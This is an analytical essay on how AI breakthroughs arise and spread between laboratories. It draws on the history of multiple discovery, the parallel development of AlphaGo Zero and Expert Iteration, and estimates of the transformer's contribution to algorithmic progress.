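# Incremental and fundamental progress in AI research, and how laboratories share ideas

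## Incremental progress, fundamental progress and the routes by which ideas spread

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes both from finding new methods and from carrying known methods further with more computing power, more data and better engineering. Frontier laboratories, the organisations that train the most capable general models of their time (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), use the word "breakthrough" for both. When one of them announces a large advance but releases few details, forecasters have to judge whether its rivals are months or years behind. That depends on how much of the advance was already public, how many other groups were working towards it, and how quickly the rest will get out.

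Recent benchmark scores give a rough first estimate of how long a model keeps the lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held the highest score for 352 days. Between the end of that lead and June 2026, seventeen models held the top score, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

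Judging by these numbers, rivals usually appear to be months behind at most, but the time a model stays at the top is a poor measure of how long rivals need to catch up. Going by the dates in Epoch AI's table, three of the six longest leads ended when OpenAI overtook one of its own models: o1 overtook o1-mini, GPT-5 overtook o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only half a point, while the uncertainty interval around each score is nine or ten points wide. An average over 50 benchmarks can also hide one laboratory's much longer lead in a single skill. Open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag somewhat further behind, but Epoch AI's review of 2025 still put the best of them within a year of the frontier.

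### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

The term "fundamental progress" conflates new ideas, large effects and sudden effects, any one of which can occur without the other two.

*Classics in Historiography of Science*, citing a 1961 paper by the sociologist Robert Merton, recounts that the eighteenth-century natural philosopher Henry Cavendish made many discoveries that were unknown after his death and that others later made again. His ideas were entirely new, but they had no effect on science until someone else repeated them. Even some published findings went unnoticed and entered the science only after a later rediscovery, as Merton (1963) pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*.

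OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had a large effect but contained little that was new. It kept the basic design of its predecessor, GPT-2, and increased the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) treats the benefits of such scaling as predictable, and finds that other leading laboratories were slow to recognize this.

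Soviet mathematics is a good example of ideas spreading suddenly. When the Iron Curtain fell, American mathematicians gained access within a few years to results that Soviet colleagues had built up over decades. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* retells the story of Persi Diaconis of Harvard, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems. The effect on American mathematics as a whole seems to have been modest, since neither the number of papers nor the citations to them changed much.

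The way people measure a skill can also make progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and one error spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes the task in about 11% of attempts (0.8 to the tenth power). At 95% per step, it completes about 60%. A moderate improvement in the skill therefore produces a large increase in the score. Release dates can also make progress look sudden, because a laboratory can work on a model for months and show the public all the progress on one day.

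### Revolutions and multiple discovery

The best-known account of fundamental progress is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued against the view that science steadily accumulates facts and theories. In normal periods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists adhere to a paradigm, a shared framework that gives them puzzles to solve. Anomalies then accumulate, and in a revolution scientists replace this framework with one that raises different questions. Late in his career, Kuhn shifted to what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* classifies as an evolutionary philosophy of science.

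Kuhn was writing about whole fields, so his scheme fits a single laboratory's announcement only loosely. His account of normal science is the half more useful to a forecaster. Researchers who share a framework also share a list of open puzzles, so when one group solves a puzzle, other groups were probably working on it too, whether or not the first group knew.

According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list in 1922 of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) quotes two of their cases. Five men each had a claim to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to the railroad independently. Given railroads and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Competitors can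 finish very close together. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray in February 1876, according to a passage by Brian Potter reprinted in (Roughly) Daily (2025).

Merton called these cases "multiples" and said that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. His 1961 paper held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which left discoveries with a single author to be explained. According to Brooke's review of the debate, Merton explained them as multiples that someone forestalled. He used scientists' anxiety about priority as part of his evidence.

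This stronger claim is hard to test, because almost any discovery made by one person can be explained as a race that the others abandoned when the winner published. Merton himself was more careful in 1963. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified, because historians know who solved a problem but usually do not know how many people tried and failed.

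A second difficulty is deciding when two discoveries are the same. Robert Friedel and Paul Israel, whom *Progression of the Inevitable* cites, list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. That makes Edison the twenty-fourth if any glowing filament counts, but perhaps not if the lamp had to be fit for sale in quantity. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, defines the term as the independent expression of "a similar theory, form, model, or invention", but does not specify how similar the two have to be. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used a rule instead of judgement. In data on more than 40 million articles, they counted papers as one discovery when the papers independently displaced the same earlier reference in later citations, and they found that breakthroughs tend to be multiple discoveries. The rule is consistent, but it can group together papers that made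 an older one obsolete by quite different means.

Lists of famous cases also lack a denominator. Clancy collected studies that supply one:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% had already lost the race on their current project, which implies about 2.5% over a whole project.
- In structural biology, where a central data bank records nearly all finished work, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discovery.
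- For US patents, formal disputes over who invented first touched about 0.02% of successful applications.

These studies define "the same idea" differently, which partly explains why their estimates vary. Still, most ideas seem unlikely to be rediscovered soon. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea in a given year is *p*, the chance that nobody else does so in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2–3%, the chance of a 20-year wait is 54–67%. Important ideas attract more people, so someone else is more likely to publish them. The most popular cluster of proteins, for example, drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If *p* is 10%, an illustrative figure from Clancy, the chance of a 20-year wait falls to 12%.

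Clancy infers that the fragile discoveries are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards. Frontier laboratories mostly chase the same visible targets, so it is sensible to assume by default that AI discoveries will often be duplicated. That assumption fails when one group values something the others do not, as was partly the case with GPT-3. Rethink Priorities concluded that DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories seemed to lack the insight into how useful such a model would be.

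### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In *From Tokens to Agents*, Barolo (2026) divides the subject into six components, including the pretraining data, the transformer (the network design behind most current models) and alignment (the training that makes a model's answers helpful and acceptable). Developers can improve any of these and often improve several at once, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell where a gain came from.

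Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer runs the model over a vast body of text and code, and at each point an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the piece that really came next receives a higher probability. Developers measure success by the loss, or log-perplexity, on text held out of training:

L = −(1/N) Σ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th piece of text, and N is the number of pieces. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right piece a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

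Reinforcement learning comes later, usually after some training on examples of good answers. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass tests. A grader rewards the attempts that succeed, and the training algorithm makes the steps that led to them more likely. Pretraining gives a model its broad knowledge of language and the world, and reinforcement learning can teach it to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning.

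Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each piece of text. Algorithmic progress is any improvement that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. For example, in Epoch AI's table, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0 on the ECI with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in April 2026, scores 149.7 with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴, about a seventh as much. However, Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, and better algorithms may not account for the whole reduction. Better data also reduces the compute needed, as does distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another.

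### How ideas travel

An idea can leave a laboratory by at least six routes. Papers describe the method and, if the authors choose to include them, the reasons for it. Released code and weights (a model's trained parameters) let other groups run and modify a model without knowing why it works. Staff who change jobs take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. A public demonstration shows rivals that something works, which gives them a reason to spend money on finding out how. Anyone with access to a product can see its model's outputs, and a competitor can use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Press reports, which vary in reliability, sometimes name a technique or project that the laboratory has not confirmed.

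*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines diffusion as the spread of artifacts (trained models, datasets, algorithms and code) and adds theft and leaks to the list of mechanisms. In the project's case studies, however, Rethink Priorities found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do accelerated the development of similar models most, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source training tools. Lack of compute was the main obstacle, followed by lack of engineering expertise. The ranking of accelerators may overstate the effect of simply knowing what GPT-3 could do, because OpenAI had also published a long paper on GPT-3, and anyone convinced by the publicity could look up much of the method.

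When the First World War narrowed the open routes by which ideas spread, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's work fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger that compared the titles of papers from the two camps and found that their topics drifted further apart with each year of the war. Frontier laboratories are far less isolated, because they hire from one another and can use one another's products. If they stop publishing, their research is likely to diverge too, though probably less.

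### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to every advance from AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to the gains in hacking and mathematics in 2026.

1. What was public before? Earlier papers, code and demonstrations set the point from which any competitor could start.
2. What was new? The novelty may lie in an idea, in a combination of known ideas, or only in the scale and the engineering.
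3. Who else was close? Independent work at about the same date is the best evidence that the advance did not depend on one group. Failed attempts count too, but they seldom come to light.
4. How far off trend was the result? A discontinuity, a single step worth several years of progress at the earlier rate, is a much stronger claim than a new record.
5. How long did others take to match it, and by what route? This catch-up time runs from the first public demonstration of a capability to another group's match of it. A match within weeks usually means that the second group had started before the announcement. A match after a year may mean that it learned from a paper, a new employee or the first group's model, and a forecaster who expects laboratories to publish less has to know which.

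## AlphaGo Zero and Expert Iteration, 2017

In 2017 two groups published nearly the same method for training a game-playing program, five months apart. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), at University College London, called their method Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. DeepMind used its version to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the much harder game of Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program on 18 October in *AlphaGo Zero*. Neither group's program learned from human games.

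DeepMind probably had the method first, although UCL published first. According to a footnote in the later version of UCL's paper, the original appeared after DeepMind had submitted its own paper but before *Nature* published it. UCL's original method trained a network only to choose moves. The group had also developed a network to judge who is winning, which made its method more like DeepMind's, but published that work only after DeepMind's paper came out. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that an earlier program, AlphaGo Master, already used the same algorithm when it beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, although its training started from human games. The UCL group describes the two efforts as independent, and the dates are consistent with this.

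### What both groups started from

A Go player has roughly 250 moves available at each turn, too many for a program to check every continuation. The best programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations by simulation. Each simulation follows promising moves to the edge of the explored tree and then, in the classic version, plays random moves to the end of the game to see who wins. These programs reached amateur level but stalled below professional strength, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

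DeepMind's AlphaGo made its breakthrough by adding two neural networks to the search. A policy network trained on 30 million positions from expert human games proposed moves, and a value network estimated the chance of winning. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

The UCL group and DeepMind both built on AlphaGo's published design, and both cite Guo and colleagues, who in 2014 had trained a network to imitate a tree search on Atari video games. Guo's search did not use the trained network, so the search never got stronger. UCL and DeepMind put the trained network back into the search and repeated the cycle. Silver and colleagues describe their algorithm as a form of policy iteration, a classic procedure that alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it. They also mention an earlier Tetris program that did something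 similar with simple simulations and handcrafted features.

### The training loop

Anthony and colleagues call the tree search the "expert" and the network the "apprentice". The search is slow and strong, while the network is fast and weaker. One round of training has five steps:

1. The network gives every legal move in a position a probability.
2. Tree search starts from these proposals and spends most of its simulations on the moves that keep looking good.
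3. The program records how often the search tried each move.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the network so that its proposals come closer to the search's choices, and so that its estimate of who is winning comes closer to the results of finished games.
5. The new network replaces the old one inside the search, and the next round begins.

In AlphaGo Zero, each simulation picks at every position the move *a* with the highest value of

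Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, P(a) is the network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the sum of n(a) over all moves in the position, and c is a constant. At first the second term dominates and the search follows the network's probabilities. As n(a) grows, that term shrinks and the search relies more on Q(a).

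The share of simulations that each move received, π(a), then becomes the training target for the network's probabilities p(a). Leaving aside a term that keeps the parameters small, the training algorithm minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where v is the network's forecast of the result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose the network gives a move 10%, and the search then spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The target is 50%, so training raises the network's probability for similar moves in similar positions. The next search starts from better proposals and can look further along good lines.

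Anthony and colleagues measured how much the network helps the search. A search guided by their best early network won 97% of its games against the same search without it. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. The search matters as much in the other direction. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing alone, had an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 with search. (Elo is a rating scale for players, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.)

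The two versions differed in the details:

| | Expert Iteration | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Hex on a 9 × 9 board | Go on a 19 × 19 board |
| Starting point | Imitation of a plain tree search | A network with random parameters |
| Input | Stones, and which of them connect to an edge | Stones and recent moves |
| Training positions | Independent samples, one per game | Every position from every game |
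| Target for the value estimate | Results of games played by the network alone | Results of games played with the full search |
| Judging positions in the search | Value network and simulated play to the end | Value network only |
| Simulations per move | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Test before adopting a new network | None | More than 55% of 400 games against the current best |
| Training compute | 1 | About 100,000 |

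Compute explains several of these differences. Games played with the full search give better estimates of who is winning, but UCL lacked the compute to play enough of them. Starting from a plain tree search saved UCL computation early on, though Anthony and colleagues say this was not necessary for Hex.

### Results in Hex and Go

UCL tested Expert Iteration against MoHex 1.0, the latest publicly available version of a program whose successive versions had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. Expert Iteration won 75.3% of games when both programs had 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000. The comparison somewhat favors UCL's program, because MoHex 2.0 already existed and was about 250 Elo points stronger on an 11 × 11 board. But the program's training curves were still rising when the run ended.

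DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. In the three-day run, it played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. In a 40-day run with a network twice as deep, it played 29 million games and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

The Hex experiment showed that the loop worked on a small board with modest hardware. AlphaGo Zero showed that it also worked in Go without human games, which nobody could have learned from a 9 × 9 Hex board. In December 2017, DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero also played Go, beating the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

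### The public reproductions

DeepMind published the method but not the code or the trained networks. In 2017, Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, an open-source project to reproduce the result using time that volunteers donated on their graphics processors (GPUs). By April 2018, Leela Zero was the strongest public Go program.

Facebook's AI researchers began their own attempt, ELF OpenGo, early in 2018. On 2 May, Facebook AI Research (2018) released the code and a trained model, reporting 14 wins and no losses against four of the world's top 30 players and 198–2 against Leela Zero. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller record of 20–0 against the professionals and 980–18 against Leela Zero. The professionals had unlimited time, while the program took 50 seconds a move on a single GPU.

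That model came from a run that nobody could repeat, because the team had changed the code partway through. A cleaner run on 2,000 GPUs reached superhuman strength in nine days and eventually produced a model about 150 Elo points stronger. Tian and colleagues had to choose several settings that DeepMind's papers left unspecified, including the constant c in the search formula. They consider their model "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size, but nobody outside DeepMind could test this in a match.

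KataGo then greatly reduced the computation that the method needed. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019, revised 2020) reports a run on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of the 74 or so that ELF OpenGo had used. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with equal numbers of simulations, and slightly more with equal thinking time. Wu also estimates that KataGo learned at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, whose run lasted for years, lost time to early bugs and used some of ELF OpenGo's data. Leela Zero's last networks, which were twice as deep, nevertheless became considerably stronger than ELF OpenGo at equal numbers of simulations.

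Wu got the saving from many moderate improvements. For example, each game gives the value estimate only one result to learn from, so KataGo searches most moves briefly to finish more games. It learns its move choices only from the quarter of moves that it searches in full. It also predicts who will own each point of the board at the end, so the network can learn which parts of the position it got wrong. Wu removed six groups of techniques one at a time in two-day test runs and found that each had sped up learning by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 9. He suspects that the techniques help more in longer runs and attributes part of the remaining saving to differences in implementation.

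Facebook's release came about six and a half months after AlphaGo Zero's announcement and 16 months after AlphaGo Master's online games, which had shown similar strength without revealing the method. The AlphaGo Zero paper therefore seems to have helped more than the games. However, this comparison covers only open programs, and Tian and colleagues list five proprietary ones outside DeepMind, including FineArt and Golaxy.

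### The dispute over fast progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had long argued about "foom", the idea that one AI system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the new program as evidence for his side. As he remembered the debate, Hanson had thought architecture mattered less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many firms. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than its predecessors despite having a simpler architecture.

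DeepMind's experiments support Yudkowsky on the value of architecture. When the researchers trained different networks on the same games, switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. However, the residual design came from published work on image recognition. DeepMind combined it with a component of its own, which is closer to Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky suggests.

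Yudkowsky also emphasised that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and improved as a result. The evidence that discarding it caused the improvement is weaker than the 89–11 score against AlphaGo Master suggests, because the match does not separate the effect of dropping human data from that of a longer or larger training run. In a more controlled comparison, the self-taught program needed less than 24 hours of training to beat a network of the same design that had learned to predict human moves. That shows that self-play with search beats imitating people, but it does not test a program that starts from human games and then plays itself. KataGo also started from random play, but Go-specific inputs and a few other shortcuts for Go sped up its learning by a factor of about 1.55, which suggests that human knowledge still saved compute even though superhuman play no longer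 required it.

As Yudkowsky described Hanson's view, a single laboratory should not be able to pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's special chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), DeepMind's expertise in using existing ideas, or both. The UCL paper shows that the central idea was not confined to DeepMind. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) lists Expert Iteration, UCL's name for the method, among the ingredients of AlphaGo Zero. UCL would still have needed 100,000 times as much compute to match the result, so DeepMind did have a lead in hardware and engineering. That lead was short, since Facebook matched the result within months without TPUs. But Facebook had DeepMind's papers to work from, so its speed is weak evidence of how long a secret method would have remained exclusive to DeepMind. UCL's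 work is better evidence because the group had no access to DeepMind's paper.

Yudkowsky's remaining argument was about speed. In his telling, Go programs went from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond human level in two years. DeepMind's ratings, from an internal tournament at five seconds a move, allow a rough check:

| Version | Date | Hardware for playing | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
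| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 (match) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 (match) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 (matches) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | October 2017 (publication) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Master, playing strength rose by 1,714 Elo points in 15 months, or about 114 a month. AlphaGo Zero added 327 points, about three months of progress at that rate. Its strength was therefore not a discontinuity by the standards of the AlphaGo series, although reaching it without human games was new. Ratings among a few related programs are imprecise, but an error large enough to turn three months of progress into several years is very unlikely.

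If there was a break, it came with the original AlphaGo. Progress had stalled before it, which suggests a break, as does a jump in the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that a program would beat a professional. According to Scene Wiki, an unofficial archive of the blog Astral Codex Ten, the forecast rose from 30% to 90% after AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui. The archive's page *AlphaGo* also includes the opposite argument, that AlphaGo only continued the Elo trend of earlier tree-search programs. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

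Hanson replied that he had never denied that some simple tools do one kind of task superhumanly well. Sorting algorithms and linear regression are older examples, and AlphaGo Zero was a good new one. His claim was about systems as broad as the world economy. In his experience with software, even people with many powerful tools solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways, and he doubted that finding one more tool was much evidence about whether a final tool would let its inventors overtake everyone.

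AlphaGo Zero's results cannot settle this disagreement, because Hanson's prediction was about breadth and AlphaGo Zero played one game. His argument explains why UCL's and DeepMind's loop could be simple and superhuman without implying a general system. It also means that almost no result in a narrow field could count against his view, and evidence against it would have to come from simple systems that do many things well. In a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo named GPT-2 and GPT-3 as such systems, arguing that a plain architecture with a lot of compute had beaten more specialised algorithms at their own tasks.

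Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later debated Yudkowsky on the speed of AI progress and made a bet with him, was more interested in AlphaGo Zero's training loop than in its speed. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) described tree search as a way to amplify a weak policy into a stronger one. The network then learns to reproduce the stronger policy without the computationally intensive search. Christiano hoped to replace the search with something that made a system smarter while preserving its alignment, such as letting it think for longer or break a question into parts. He warned that running tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment.

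*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed the proposal under the name Iterated Amplification and called it closely related to Expert Iteration. But OpenAI explained that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, whereas amplification has to build one from people's answers to smaller questions. A commenter on Christiano's post had made a similar point about Go: somebody always wins, even when both players move at random, and that result ties the network's predictions to real outcomes. The loop's success in Hex and Go is therefore good evidence that a system can learn from its own search where the rules determine a winner, but much weaker evidence that it can do so where people have to judge the answers.

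## The transformer and the measurement of algorithmic progress

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al.) took a component called attention from earlier translation systems and built a whole network around it. The size of the improvement depends on how much compute is used for training. In very small training runs, a modern transformer reaches a given loss with about a sixth of the compute that the older design needs. In runs the size of a notable 2023 model, the saving may be a factor of several hundred or several thousand, although nobody has trained the older design at that size to check.

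### What the transformer kept and what it removed

Before 2017, most networks for text were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word. The most common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has gates that control what stays in the summary. To translate a sentence, one recurrent network compressed it into a single list of numbers, and a second one wrote the translation from that list. Translations of long sentences were poor because the list had the same length however long the sentence was.

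Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio addressed this in 2014, in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. They kept the first network's summaries at every word and let the second network draw on all of them before choosing each word. A small extra network scored each source word's relevance, and the second network received an average of the summaries weighted by those scores, which is called attention.

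Vaswani and colleagues kept the weighted average and the split into a reading half and a writing half, but removed the recurrence. A transformer updates its representation of each word with information taken directly from the other words in the same text, and repeats this through a stack of layers. Other groups had already used attention within a single text, and the techniques that make such deep stacks trainable also came from published work. The new contributions were a faster way of computing the scores, the use of several attention calculations side by side in each layer, and the finding that a network without recurrence could translate better than the best existing systems.

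Like Google, Gehring and colleagues at Facebook dropped recurrence. Their translation system, published in May 2017, replaced it with convolutions, which combine each word with its near neighbours, and used attention only to link the encoder and decoder. OpenAI released its first GPT model, a transformer, in June 2018, so the design had reached a competitor through the open literature within a year.

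### Attention in four steps

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. From this list it computes three more, using tables of numbers that it learned in training: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys serve to find the relevant tokens, and the values carry the information that moves between them. For each token, the calculation runs as follows:

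1. The network multiplies the token's query with the key of every token that it may draw on, number by number, and adds up the products. A high sum marks a relevant token.
2. It divides each sum by √d, where d is the length of the query, so that long queries do not produce extreme scores.
3. It converts the scores *s* into weights that add up to 1, using *w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ).
4. It averages the values with these weights and passes the result on.

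In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", the word "it" might give scores of 2 to "cat", 1 to "slept" and 0 to "because". If only these three words matter, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the new representation of "it" draws mostly on "cat". An average ignores word order, so the designers had to add information about each token's position.

Dropping recurrence also let networks train faster. A recurrent network cannot process the hundredth token until it has finished the ninety-ninth, because each summary depends on the one before. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in sequence, and a graphics processor, which can do thousands of multiplications at once, is idle for much of that time. When a transformer trains, the whole text is already available, so the computer can calculate the scores for all 1,000 tokens together. A mask hides the later tokens from each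 position so that the model cannot copy the answer. Transformers can also process the tokens of a prompt together, but they still generate text one token at a time.

The estimates of algorithmic progress below count FLOP, so they leave out this gain in speed. The speedup probably mattered a great deal, because it let developers use many chips at once and so reach the scales where the transformer's other advantage became large.

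### The search for a factor of 22,000

Ho and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of historical language models and estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They credited the switch from LSTMs to transformers with a factor of about 60, but a precise breakdown of the total by invention was still missing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inventions accounted for the gain by retraining models with and without them.

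They measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new method needs C / f(C), then f(C) is the gain. Earlier work mostly treated f as a constant. For a scale-dependent innovation, f grows with C, so no single number describes how good the innovation is.

The group began with ablations, experiments that swap out one component of a model to see what it contributed. Starting from a small modern transformer, they restored older choices for five parts:

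- the activation function, a simple non-linear step inside each layer
- the encoding of positions
- the normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range
- the schedule that sets how far each update moves the parameters
- the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into updates

No single change gave as much as a factor of 4, and most gave much less. The Adam optimizer and a newer form of normalisation each gave a factor of about 2.

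The gains also overlapped. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), the changes that separate an early transformer from a modern one should have multiplied to 3.5, but together they gave only 1.3. The whole move from an LSTM to a modern transformer came to 6.3. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other people's work for three improvements that they could not easily test:

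- a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token
- a factor of 3 for better training text
- a factor of 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens

The product is about 60, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

To find the rest, they trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 to 11.2 million for the LSTMs, and put equal effort into tuning the learning rate of each. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss fell as a power of compute, and it fell faster for transformers. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

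No other comparison in these experiments showed a clear difference in slope. A "retro" transformer, with four older components put back, improved with compute at nearly the same rate as the modern one, and so did a transformer trained with an older optimizer.

Extending the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models of 2023, the group arrived at this account:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share in log terms |
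|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 725× | 74% |
| Better balance of model size and text (Chinchilla) | 3.7× | 15% |
| Scale-independent changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 11% |
| Total | 6,930× | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, it is natural to measure their shares on a log scale, where every tenfold gain counts the same regardless of which change came first. On this scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for close to 90% of the total, which is also the figure Gundlach and colleagues gave in their 2026 abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their total differs from Ho and colleagues' 22,000 by a factor of 3.2.

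The scale-dependent share varies less than the total between versions of the paper. Another version, with LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters, puts the total at 3,360 and the move to the early transformer at 352. Its somewhat larger LSTMs and revised set-up halved the total, but the scale-dependent share is still 88%.

### How much rests on extrapolation

A simplified version of the calculation shows why the total moves so easily. Forethought reads the transformer's gain over the LSTM as about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. If the gain g is a power of compute, g = k · Cᵇ, the two points determine b:

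b = log(28 / 6) / log(10¹⁷ / 10¹⁵) = 0.669 / 2 ≈ 0.334

The gain thus grows roughly with the cube root of compute. The group's trend line for notable models reaches about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025, which is two million times 10¹⁷. Extending the power law that far gives

g = 28 × (2 × 10⁶)^0.334 ≈ 28 × 127 ≈ 3,600

Only the factor of 28 is close to anything tested by experiment. The other factor, 127, is based on the assumption that a line fitted to tiny models stays straight over six more orders of magnitude.

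The slope is uncertain too, and over an extrapolation this long, raising the exponent by only 0.05 doubles the result. From the same experiments, Epoch AI estimates a gain of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those points give an exponent of 0.42, which extrapolates to a gain of about 18,000 at 2 × 10²³, five times the first estimate. Gundlach and colleagues' total for 2025 is 21,400. Without the factor of two for mixture of experts, it is about 10,700, which falls between the two estimates.

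Other estimates at intermediate scales are lower, so the extrapolation calls for some caution. The group's line implies that the transformer improved compute efficiency about 91 times at 2017 compute levels, or 77 times in the version with larger LSTMs. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, put the gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale after reviewing the literature with colleagues at the University of Chicago. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same team's figure as 20 to 50 times at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the cube-root rule predicts 130. These estimates are all rough and use different baselines.

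A poorly tuned LSTM could also exaggerate the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. When they switched off just one setting, dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They concede that a more thorough search for good settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope.

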